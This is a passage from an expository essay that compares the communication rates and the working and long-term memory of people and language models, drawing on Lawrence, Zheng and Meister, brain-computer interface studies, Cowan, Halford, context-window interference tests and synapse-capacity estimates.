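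Most readers have no copy of the model and could not run it in their heads, so its text can give them new information. For these readers, 400 bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how fast a model could supply information if its prose is as varied as ordinary English, and the rate is lower if the model relies on stock phrases.

A model also cannot add information about a matter that neither its training nor its prompt contains. Suppose a customer types a 200-character request for a letter of complaint and gets back 2,000 characters. The request contained about 200 bits, so the letter can reflect no more than that about what the customer wants. The model supplies the rest from general knowledge or by guessing. A secretary who had never met the customer would be under the same limit.

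Even the figure of forty typists can be misleading for decisions. A model might spend twenty seconds writing a 2,000-token assessment of a loan application and then recommending yes or no. The text contains about 8,000 bits, but the decision is at most one bit. A loan officer who takes an hour to decide also conveys at most one bit. The model is 180 times faster at this task, a ratio calculated from the two times rather than from typing speed.

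### Lawrence's embodiment factor

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence thinks the important difference lies in how much an agent can communicate relative to how much it computes. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, calls this the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

For a desktop computer, he uses 10 billion operations per second and a connection of 1 billion bits per second. Its factor is therefore 10, meaning it can send out one bit for every 10 operations it performs. For a person, he uses 10¹⁸ operations per second and 100 bits per second, rounded up from a published estimate of 60 for talking and reading, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶.

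In *Leading with AI*, a talk to bankers, Lawrence (2025) argues that everyone is locked in compared with a machine, as Jean-Dominique Bauby was after a stroke left him able to move only one eyelid. Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a book by blinking as someone went through the alphabet. Each word took two minutes, which at 12 bits a word is 6 bits per minute. An ordinary speaker manages about 2,000 bits per minute and a computer billions.

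(His 2,000 bits per minute comes to about 33 bits per second, against Zheng and Meister's 13 for the same speaking speed, because he allows 12 bits for a word where they allow 5.)

Lawrence concludes that because people can share so little of what they think, they have to choose carefully what to say and rely on their listeners to supply the rest. He illustrates this with a scene a screenwriter told him. A man comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he already knows her mother is gravely ill. Hardly any information passes between them, but each has a detailed idea of what the other knows and feels. Lawrence suggests that people's sense of self, and perhaps consciousness, developed from this need to model one another while communicating so little.

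Lawrence compares a person to a racing car on bicycle wheels and a computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine but can use all of its power. Computers can send each other their internal states, so they don't need to guess at them. They can also predict people without understanding them. Software that chooses advertisements or news items learns from records of what millions of people clicked on, and Lawrence worries that it serves their impulses rather than their considered aims. He therefore fears machines without self-awareness more than machines with it, and wants systems that can explain their decisions in terms people understand.

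The human factor depends heavily on the figure for the brain, which Lawrence marks with a question mark. The figure is an estimate of the computing needed to simulate a whole brain, which may be far more than the useful computing the brain does. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes many more operations than the arithmetic the calculator does. Published estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude.

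Lawrence's own results also differ. In the talk he expresses the factor as the time needed to communicate one second's computation. For a person he gives 15 billion years in one place and 5 billion in another, and only the 15 billion figure follows from the 16 billion billion operations per second he cites there. The numbers from 2017 give about 300 million years. Still, a person who communicates 100 bits per second would match the desktop's factor of 10 only if the brain performed 1,000 operations per second, which is far too low. The brain estimate therefore affects the size of the gap but can't reverse it.

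The communication half of the ratio is a bigger problem. Lawrence uses a raw data rate for the computer and something close to a task-relevant rate for the person. A Rubin chip communicating through its network link has a factor of about 10,000. When the model described above writes English, it performs 200 billion operations for each token, which carries 4 bits, so its factor is 50 billion and it looks locked in too.

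Machines, however, can choose which channel to use. A chip could send all 100 gigabytes of a model's parameters over its network link in under half a second, and a second chip of the same kind could then do whatever the first can. People can't copy their skills this way. A surgeon can pass on thirty years of experience only by talking and demonstrating, and the trainee needs years to absorb it. This difference holds whatever the right figure for the brain turns out to be.

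### Musk's "bandwidth problem"

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly because human communication is slow. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". He hoped a high-bandwidth interface would allow people to be "symbiotic with AI".

He is right that typing is slow. Someone who types 40 words a minute conveys about 3.3 bits per second. Dictating at 160 words a minute would raise that to 13, but this requires only a microphone. For a healthy person, an implant would be worth the surgery only if it were faster than speech, and that requires thoughts to form faster than people can say them.

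Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any interface. They suggest that he use a telephone, since engineers matched its data rate to speech. They call the belief that our inner life runs faster than this "the Musk illusion". At any moment a person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, and because each is available, it feels as if all of them could happen at once, but in practice they happen one after another.

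Their evidence is that people doing tasks with little or no movement, such as studying a cube or choosing a secret object, do not process information much faster than typists. That counts against the idea that the hands are holding back much faster thought. The evidence is indirect, because the experimenters had to infer what was happening in people's minds from what they later did or said.

Jiang notes that the main rhythms of brain activity have similar frequencies in all mammals, even though brain volume differs several thousandfold among them and signals have further to travel in a larger brain. One explanation, proposed by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, is that the brain's timing has to match that of the muscles, whose proteins are much the same in every mammal. A brain that evolved to run a body at that pace would have gained little from forming plans thousands of times faster.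 Jiang's argument makes an enormous hidden stream of intentions less plausible, but it doesn't give a figure for the limit, and a stream five or ten times faster than speech would be compatible with it.

### What existing interfaces achieve

The slowest interfaces read signals from outside the skull. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou compared one with a mouse in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a peer-reviewed study from April 2026. Brainfingers is a headband with six forehead sensors that pick up muscle tension, eye movements and a little brain activity. The wearer clicks by tensing the jaw. Forty-eight people without disabilities used both devices to hit circular targets. The researchers calculated the information rate by Fitts's method, adjusting for how widely each person's clicks scattered. The headband averaged 0.35 bits per second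 for pointing along a line and 0.43 for pointing across a plane, while the mouse averaged 6.0 and 5.2.

The comparison favours the mouse, because the participants had used one for years and had about an hour of training with the headband. But earlier studies of other non-implanted devices, which the same researchers cite, also found rates below 1 bit per second.

Implants do better. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 system that turned a paralysed person's attempts at handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A 2023 system decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which would be 5.2 bits per second if every word were right.

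| Way of communicating | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with a single brain-wave sensor, clicking by blinking | 0.12 |
| Pointing with brain waves from the movement areas | 0.18 |
| Pointing with the Brainfingers headband | 0.35–0.43 |
| Pointing with a headset that detects responses to visual signals | 0.82 |
| Attempted handwriting through an implant (2021) | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech through an implant (2023) | up to 5.2 |
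| Pointing with a mouse | 5.2–6.0 |
| Typing, advanced | 10 |
| Speaking English | 13 |

The rates for pointing and for text are not strictly comparable, because pointing rates are based on precision and text rates on characters. The best implant in the table reaches about 40 per cent of the rate of natural speech, which is an enormous improvement for someone who cannot speak or move but would be slower than talking for someone who can. The two implants in the table are several years old, but Jiang still cited both as examples of high performance in July 2026.

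Additional electrodes can be useful even though human output is slow. The signals that reflect a person's intention are faint, spread over a wide area and mixed with a lot of other activity. Jiang points out that an implant may therefore have to record at a very high raw data rate to recover a few bits per second reliably. More electrodes can also let the user steer a robotic arm smoothly instead of choosing between "left" and "right".

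### Restoring an experience

Besides doubting Musk, Zheng and Meister question whether most patients need high-rate implants. Surgeons have put electrodes in the eyes of blind people to replace the signals from damaged retinas. After decades of work, all the recipients remain legally blind, and the main companies in the field have closed. A camera and software that describe the scene aloud could supply the few bits per second that a person uses. Most paralysed people can talk, so they could direct a robot with a few spoken words.

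Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it develops implants, objects that treating the brain's speed as a limit on brain-computer interfaces confuses completing a task with experiencing it. Its paper *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* describes an imaginary fairground game in which a player sees a picture on a screen and throws a basketball at the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for one bit. A disabled player could hear a computer announce "cat", say "left" and have a robotic arm take the shot. That would convey the same bit, but the player would miss the experience that makes the game worth playing. Similarly, a spoken description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it.

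This is a good reason to build implants that carry more than 10 bits per second for people who have lost their sight or movement, but it doesn't support Musk's plan. Paradromics accepts that conscious decisions may level off at around 10 bits per second, and it bases its case on the much larger flow of sensation and movement around those decisions, which healthy people already have.

### What a faster implant would show

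If an implant did produce text faster than people talk, it would be important to know why. Jiang distinguishes recorded signals, brain states that software can tell apart, and confirmed expression, which helps to sort out the possible reasons.

Suppose a researcher plays an animal one of 1,024 known sounds every tenth of a second, and software identifies each sound from an implant's recordings. Each identification provides 10 bits, so the implant carries 100 bits per second. That rate is a fair measure of the hardware and software, but it doesn't indicate how fast a person could communicate through the same device, because the animal hasn't expressed anything.

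The same difficulty arises when people use language. An implant may detect words that the user is reading silently, imagining or deciding not to say. Transmitting all of these would raise the output, but the user would not have meant to share much of it. Jiang holds that a decoded word becomes the user's own statement only when the user selects and confirms it, and expects this step to become the limit on communication speed as decoding improves.

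Predictive software can also inflate the rate. Suppose a language model drafts four versions of a 1,000-character email, and the user picks one in five seconds by thinking of its number. The text appears at 200 characters per second, or 2,400 words a minute, but the user has made only one choice among four, which is 2 bits in five seconds, or 0.4 bits per second. Such a system might be extremely convenient, but its speed comes from the model, and pressing a key to choose a draft would be just as convenient.

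A convincing test would remove these contributions. It would use messages that the software could not guess, count only what the user confirmed as correct, and run for several minutes so that a short burst could not decide the result. The user would also have to make up the message, because copying a text can be no faster than reading it. The threshold needs to be well above 160 words a minute, since trainers recommend that speed for listeners' comfort and many people can talk faster. A result of 25 bits per second would show that speaking had been slowing people down somewhat, but it would be consistent with Zheng and Meister, whose table includes estimates of 30 to 50 for some activities. A steady 100 bits per second would refute them and be the first direct evidence of the fast inner stream that Musk assumes.

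Sending information into the brain also has limits. The optic nerve can already carry up to 100 million bits per second, so people's limit of 10 bits per second does not come from a shortage of raw input. Jiang thinks it unlikely that physical skills could be loaded into the brain as a computer loads a file, as some enthusiasts hope. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the response of her muscles and the corrections she has learned to make by ear, so copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not reproduce it. Stimulation might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or ideas into the brain.

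A person with an implant that transmitted 100 bits per second would still communicate more slowly than machines. She would write at a quarter of the speed of one language model producing 100 tokens per second, and the chip running that model could send data over its network link 18 billion times faster than she could.

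## Working memory in people and machines

A faster connection would not by itself let anyone consider more things at once. That depends on working memory, the information a person can hold and manipulate in mind over a few seconds. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in her head uses it to keep the 60 while she works out the 42. If she doesn't repeat the 60 to herself, she retains it for about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

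### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate of working memory's size is seven items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together two kinds of experiment. People identifying tones conveyed about 2.5 bits per judgment, enough to tell about six tones apart (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). People could also repeat a list of about seven items straight after hearing it. Miller only cautiously raised the possibility that the similarity between the two numbers was more than a coincidence.

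The estimate that people can keep seven separate things in mind was too high, because people remember more by repeating a list under their breath and grouping its items. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments with words, pictures and sounds, and concluded that the underlying limit averages about four. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, put it at three to five meaningful items in young adults. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people recalled about three when Chen and Cowan prevented them from rehearsing.

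### Counting what someone holds in mind

Much of the evidence for a capacity of four items comes from change-detection tasks. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) describes the usual version. A participant sees several coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again with one of them marked. On some trials the marked square has changed colour, and the participant has to say whether it has.

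A hit is a change that the participant reports, and a false alarm is a report of a change that didn't happen. If H is the proportion of hits, F the proportion of false alarms and N the number of squares, the number of squares held in mind is

k = N(H − F)

To see why, suppose the participant remembers k of the N squares. The marked square is one of them with probability k/N, and then the answer is right. Otherwise the participant guesses "changed" with some probability g. So

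H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g  F = (1 − k/N)g

Subtracting F from H removes the effect of guessing and leaves k/N. If someone sees eight squares, reports 70 per cent of the changes and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of the trials without a change, k is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 4.

Young adults often average between 3 and 4 on this test, although several experiments have produced averages from 4.9 to 5.8. The formula can't give a number larger than N, so a person who could hold four squares but sees only three will score at most 3. It also assumes constant attention, so if someone who can hold four squares looks away on one trial in ten, the score drops to 3.6.

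Some psychologists still defend a figure close to seven. Juan Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan counted only the objects people remember and left out the attention they need for the procedure, such as remembering which key to press for which answer. Morra and colleagues compared the squares test with a task that Pascual-Leone designed, in which people learn a separate key press for each of nine visual features and then respond to figures that combine several of them. This task gave an estimate one unit higher than the squares test did with a brief display, and the researchers concluded that both tests measure the same capacity but the squares test uses one unit of it for the procedure. Showing the squares for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds also raised the estimate, probably because people had time to group them. "About four" therefore applies to unrelated items seen briefly, and the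 estimate can vary by an item or two depending on the method.

### Chunks, and why bits do not fit

Few people can repeat the digits 9 1 1 0 0 7 1 0 1 1 2 3 after hearing them once, since the usual span is about eight digits. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* groups them as 911 007 101 123, which many Americans find easy because they recognise an emergency number, James Bond, a beginners' course and the start of counting. A chunk is a group that memory treats as one item because the person has already learned it. The twelve digits make four chunks for someone who recognises all four groups, but six for someone who has never heard of 911 and has to remember its three digits separately.

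Working memory can't be measured as a fixed number of bits, because four chunks can carry different amounts of information. Four chunks that encode twelve random digits carry 12 × 3.32, or about 40 bits, while four unrelated digits, each its own chunk, carry only 13. The number of bits also depends on what the listener knows. If she knows that the experimenter picks each group of digits from a list of 16 famous numbers, each group carries 4 bits and all four carry 16, although she has the same four chunks in mind.

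A chunk can also stand for something much larger. A singer who keeps four song titles in mind can sing a thousand words, because the words are in long-term memory and the titles are enough to retrieve them. The number of bits in working memory depends on whether its definition includes those words.

Measuring memory in chunks is difficult because the number people can recall depends on the material. They recall about eight digits but only about six words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. Large chunks are also harder to remember than small ones. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which recall tended to worsen as a list grew longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. One explanation is that some chunks break up into their parts.

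### How many variables people can relate

To judge a complicated situation, a person has to combine pieces of information as well as remember them. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested how many variables people can combine. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference may be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. If this difference between carrot and chocolate cake also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way. A person has to consider all the variables together to understand the interaction, because the effect of each depends on the others.

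The researchers recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience of reading such data. Each problem showed made-up results as a bar chart, and the participant had to choose the wording that described the results correctly. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32.

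A problem with more variables could be harder because there is more to read. To rule this out, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also had 8 bars in total and a similar amount of text. They likewise compared a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. With five variables, participants did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four interacting variables are at the limit of what people can process. Participants' confidence also fell as the problems became more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. He warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and so make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or in an unusual combination of circumstances.

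This is stronger evidence about human judgment than the squares test, because the participants had relevant experience and had the data in front of them. But people can still think about problems with more than four variables if they can split them up. If a flat's rent depends on its size and, separately, on its district, a tenant can consider the two in turn. The experiment deliberately excluded such problems. It also used invented data, so participants couldn't rely on familiar patterns, whereas a doctor who has seen the same combination of symptoms many times may recognise it as a single chunk.

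Cowan's four items and Halford's four variables are different limits. Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2001) argued in *Processing capacity limits are not explained by storage limits* that a limit on what people can store does not explain a limit on what they can work out. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed that the two limits are related. The first is the number of items a person can keep active, and the second is the number of relationships between those items that the person can use in reasoning.

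### Paper, diagrams and software

Outside the laboratory, people usually supplement their working memory by writing things down, and they organize what they write so that they need only a little of it at a time. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, shows how much this can reduce searching. Finding one document in a heap of 256 could require looking at all of them. If the documents are sorted into four cabinets with four drawers each, four folders in each drawer and four documents in each folder, finding one takes four choices among four options, or 16 items to consider at most. In general, someone who can compare C items at a time can search N items by considering about C log_C N of them.

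Notation helps in a similar way. The equation Ax = b can stand for hundreds of equations with hundreds of unknowns, and a mathematician can manipulate it as a relation between three objects. John Napier devised logarithms, which replace multiplication with addition, in the early 1600s because he found long multiplication tedious and prone to error. Aenugu argues that many advances in mathematics came about because people could not keep enough in mind to use the older methods.

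Diagrams can make relationships easier to see. Two displays of the same information may still require different amounts of work from the reader. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali (2015) trace this distinction to Larkin and Simon. Practice matters too, since the choice between a bar graph and a line graph made less difference to experts than to novices.

These aids greatly extend what people can store and find. They do less to increase the number of things a person can relate at once, because the person has to bring each item on the page back to mind before combining it with the others. Halford's participants could not interpret five variables together, even with the whole chart in view.

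People get round this by dividing a problem into steps or by turning several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives speed as an example. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation between three quantities, but a driver reads it as the position of a needle. That is enough for her to obey a speed limit, but to work out how her speed would change if the same journey took longer, she has to think about distance and time again.

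Software can also combine variables for people. A mortgage calculator works out a monthly payment from the loan amount, interest rate, term and fees, and it could handle fifty more variables just as easily. Its user can act on the result without holding any of them in mind. But to understand why the payment went up, she has to examine the relationships between them a few at a time.

### Processor memory and context windows

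An ordinary computer's memory works by address. A program that stores the number 125 at an address and reads it back later gets exactly 125, apart from rare hardware faults. If it then stores 130 at the same address, the 125 is gone. Storing similar numbers at nearby addresses does not affect what the program reads back.

A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The computer stores the results of processing each token in the window. To produce the next token, the model calculates a weight for each earlier one and combines the stored results according to these weights, a process called attention. The answer can be wrong even when the stored results are accurate, if the model gives too much weight to the wrong part of the text.

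Leading models such as Gemini 3 had context windows on the scale of millions of tokens by the end of 2025, according to *AI Meets Brain* (2025), although long texts still took a lot of computation to process. A million tokens is enough for eight novels of the length used earlier.

The ratio of a million tokens to four chunks, 250,000, means very little because psychologists define working memory by what people do with its contents, which includes selecting some items, changing them and shutting out others. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard context window as a passive, read-only buffer with no explicit means of doing this. In that respect, the window is more like the papers on a reader's desk than the thoughts in her head. Unlike the reader, though, the model can draw on every page for each word it writes.

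Language models do very well on memory tests of the size that psychologists give people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on human memory tasks, and they scored close to the maximum, including GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. To get more humanlike results, the researchers had to make a model answer from a separate store with a small capacity, modelled on the human limit of about four chunks.

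### Many similar items in one text

Longer texts are a better test of how much of its context window a model can use. The original "needle in a haystack" benchmark tests whether a model can find one distinctive fact in a mass of unrelated text. Newer benchmarks, such as Michelangelo from Google DeepMind and MRCR from OpenAI, include similar items that a model might confuse. Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *Unable to Forget* that these benchmarks get harder mainly because the text gets longer, so a low score could come from the length or from the similar items.

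They separated the two with a task in which the right answer is easy to locate. The model reads a stream of updates, such as a patient's successive blood-pressure readings, and has to give the latest value. In the main experiment, the values were words. The model read between 3 and 400 updates for each of 46 categories, in mixed order, and then had to state the last word for each category.

All but the smallest models started with perfect scores. Accuracy then fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. At 400 updates per category, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. At first, the wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. With more updates, the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared in the text.

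A second experiment kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, got nearly everything right with two categories but less than 5 per cent with 46, a drop that length alone can't explain.

Larger models resisted interference better, but the advertised length of the context window made no detectable difference. Size and window length together explained only about a quarter of the variation among the 30 models analysed, so other features must matter a good deal. Telling a model to forget the earlier updates hardly helped, and many of its errors then came from just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up question and answer, as though an earlier task had ended, worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

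Wang and Sun contrast this steady decline with experiments on people, whose accuracy levels off as outdated items accumulate. The comparison needs care, because nobody with room for four chunks could keep track of 46 categories without writing anything down. People also mix up similar items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) found that when people misremembered a word from a list, they mostly gave another word from the list and very rarely one from outside it.

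The tests ended in May 2025, several generations of models ago, so the percentages don't show how current systems perform. Distinguishing the length of a window from resistance to interference is still useful for newer models, because a larger window can also hold more outdated values.

### A number that nobody wrote down

People can keep something in mind without saying it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can too. They told each of 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about each number 200 times, starting afresh each time. A player who really picks a number would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the proportions of yes answers for the ten numbers should add up to 1.

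For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always said no, whichever number the researchers asked about. One version of GPT-4o had a plausible total of 1.085, but it rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. Apparently none of these models had settled on a number, and each answered according to what seemed likely.

In another game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things by weight, size or hardness. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a stable hidden choice, but their own checks support this only partly, because most of the failures remained when the model had nothing to remember. GPT-4o succeeded in only 21 per cent of games when it was told at each step what the object was, and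 in 27.5 per cent when it was also given the correct rankings of the objects.

The models tested are old, and a model can easily avoid the problem in the number game by writing its number in notes that stay in its context window, as a person might write it on a slip of paper. The result matters mainly when a model claims to have something in mind that isn't in the text.

### The same contract for a lawyer and a model

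In a fair comparison, the person can use her normal aids. Suppose a lawyer, who may take notes, and a language model each have to answer a question about a 100,000-word contract full of cross-references. The contract is as long as the novel in the earlier comparison of reading speeds, so the lawyer needs about seven hours to read it once, while a chip needs a second or two at best. The contract takes up an eighth of a million-token context window.

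The lawyer has to work out what a supplier owes for delivering three weeks late. The answer depends on the delivery date, the daily penalty, the maximum penalty and an exemption for strikes, which are in four different places in the contract. She can find these clauses and copy them onto one sheet instead of remembering the contract. She can then subtract the days lost to a strike, multiply the remaining days by the daily penalty and apply the maximum. Writing down each result keeps the number of items she must hold in mind well within four, and she could deal with ten clauses in the same way. Her main risks are running out of time and overlooking a cross-reference. The limit Halford found would matter if several clauses each changed the meaning of the others, so that she could not settle any of them first.

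The model has every clause in its window, so it doesn't need to leaf back and forth, but it can still miss a clause or combine clauses wrongly. The interference experiments point to a further risk if the parties have amended the contract. After five amendments to the delivery date, the window contains six dates for the same delivery, and only the last one counts. The contract has the same structure as Wang and Sun's tests, but on a far smaller scale, and even medium-sized models from early 2025 made no mistakes at the lightest loads in those tests. A register with hundreds of entries, each changed hundreds of times, would be much harder.

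Lawyers already handle amended contracts by preparing a consolidated version that contains only the terms now in force. This spares a human reader from comparing the amendments, and it would similarly help a model by keeping outdated dates out of its context window.

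## Long-term memory in people and machines

The lawyer also relies on knowledge that is in neither the contract nor her notes, such as how courts have treated strikes in earlier cases. This knowledge comes from her long-term memory, which can keep information for a lifetime. In a language model, the closest equivalent is its parameters. Estimates of how much a person's long-term memory holds range from about 125 megabytes to 50 terabytes, a factor of 400,000. The highest estimate is based on what the brain's connections could record, a middle one on what a person could take in, and the lowest on what people actually remember.

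### Counting synapses

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell influences another. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses. A synapse that could only be on or off would hold 1 bit, and one with 32 distinguishable strengths would hold 5 bits.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to count the distinct strengths a synapse can have. Occasionally one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so they would be identical if the brain set strengths with perfect precision. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets strengths.

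The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They measured the volume of the bulb on which each synapse sits, since a larger bulb means a stronger synapse. With data from two more rats, they had 17 usable pairs. The standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3 per cent of the average volume, and the largest bulb had 60 times the volume of the smallest. For an observer to tell two neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time, a common standard in perception research, each size has to be about 17 per cent larger than the last. The number of sizes that fit into the range is

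log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, later reanalysed the hippocampal block with a different method and found 24 synapse sizes, give or take about five. Some sizes were more common than others, which lowered the entropy from 4.6 bits to 4.1. At 4.1 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold about 51 terabytes. Zheng and Meister use 5 bits, which gives 62 terabytes, and round the result to 50. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives a more popular figure of a quadrillion bytes. That is 20 times as much, and would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each.

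Estimating the capacity of a whole human brain from 17 pairs of rat synapses is a large extrapolation. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022) reported in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* that synaptic capacity varies even within the hippocampus and depends on whether stimulation has recently strengthened the synapses.

A bigger problem is that the brain has to retrieve its memories. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes the information an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse from the information a network can store and reliably retrieve through the firing of its cells. The retrievable amount can be far smaller. In the Hopfield network, a standard mathematical model of memory, N cells with about N² connections can store roughly 0.14N patterns of N bits each, or 0.14 bits per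 connection. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 1.75 terabytes instead of 50. Real brains are not Hopfield networks, and *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that the theory of information in connections is much less developed than the theory of information in firing.

Synapses are also unreliable, and many signals that arrive at one have no effect on the next cell. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that passes on half its signals must average over about 145 signals to reach the precision they observed. At one signal per second, that takes nearly two and a half minutes. People recall a name in about a second, so the brain must combine many synapses or manage with less precision.

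Some biologists doubt that synapses store lasting memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists several problems with the idea, many of them collected by Samuel Gershman. Most of the bulbs in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, and fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the machinery that reads DNA could hold memories, and calls part of this proposal speculation. If he is right, 50 terabytes is not an upper bound, because it leaves out the main place where memories are stored.

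### What a lifetime could put in

Zheng and Meister derive a much tighter limit on memory from the rate at which people absorb information. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the pace of a speed-card champion, but at the record holder's 17.7 bits per second, the total would be 7 gigabytes.

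People are also born with some information. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Most of that differs little from person to person or has nothing to do with the brain. The total is under 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the synapse count.

The two results are compatible. A full description of one brain's wiring would have to include many details set by rules of growth or by chance, just as a full recording of television static has to include every speck. Those details add bits to the description but record nothing about the person's life. Zheng and Meister infer that the brain has enough capacity to store memories very inefficiently, for instance by keeping many copies.

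### What people turn out to remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much information people gain and how much they lose again, without relying on the anatomy or the maximum rate (Landauer, 1986, *How Much Do People Remember?*). *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments Landauer drew on. People read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory could help. Often a second group took the test without having seen or heard the material, because an intelligent person can guess many of the answers.

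A simplified example shows how to convert test scores into bits. Suppose people read a passage at four words per second. A later test removes some of the words and offers two candidates for each gap. People who never read the passage choose correctly 60 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty per word. Readers choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. Readers therefore gained 0.5 bits per word, or 2 bits per second of reading.

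According to Merkle, people in Landauer's experiments remembered about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that rate would add up to somewhat more than a billion bits. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about a thirtieth of what Zheng and Meister estimate a person who never slept would take in over a lifetime. Landauer aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

### Thousands of pictures

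People seem to remember pictures too well for such a small memory store. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* describes two classic experiments. In one, participants saw 2,560 slides for ten seconds each and recognised over 90 per cent of them several days later. In the other, they saw 10,000 images and picked the familiar one from a pair 83 per cent of the time.

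Recognition takes fewer bits than it seems to. Suppose memory files each picture under one of M equally likely codes, and a person shown a pair chooses the picture whose code is on file. She has to guess only when the new picture happens to share a code with one of the N old ones. Her error rate is then

½(1 − e^(−N/M))

For 10,000 pictures and 17 per cent errors, M is about 24,000, so each code needs 14.6 bits and all 10,000 fit into 18 kilobytes. The same calculation gives 13.5 bits for each slide, or 1.35 bits per second of viewing, a little below Landauer's rate.

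The new pictures in these tests looked quite different from the old ones, so remembering a brief description such as "dog on a beach" may have been enough to tell them apart. People can also miss large changes in everyday life. In one experiment, a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions. Two people then carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and another stranger took the first one's place behind it. About half the pedestrians did not notice.

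Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and colleagues (2008) set a harder test in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. Participants saw 2,500 objects for three seconds each. They then had to tell an object they had seen from a different kind of object (92 per cent correct), another of the same kind (88 per cent) or the same object in a different state (87 per cent). *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* gives everyday equivalents of the harder choices, such as whether a knife was serrated or smooth and whether a toaster oven was open or closed. Brady's team estimated that this accuracy requires storing about 18 bits per object, or 6 bits per second of viewing.

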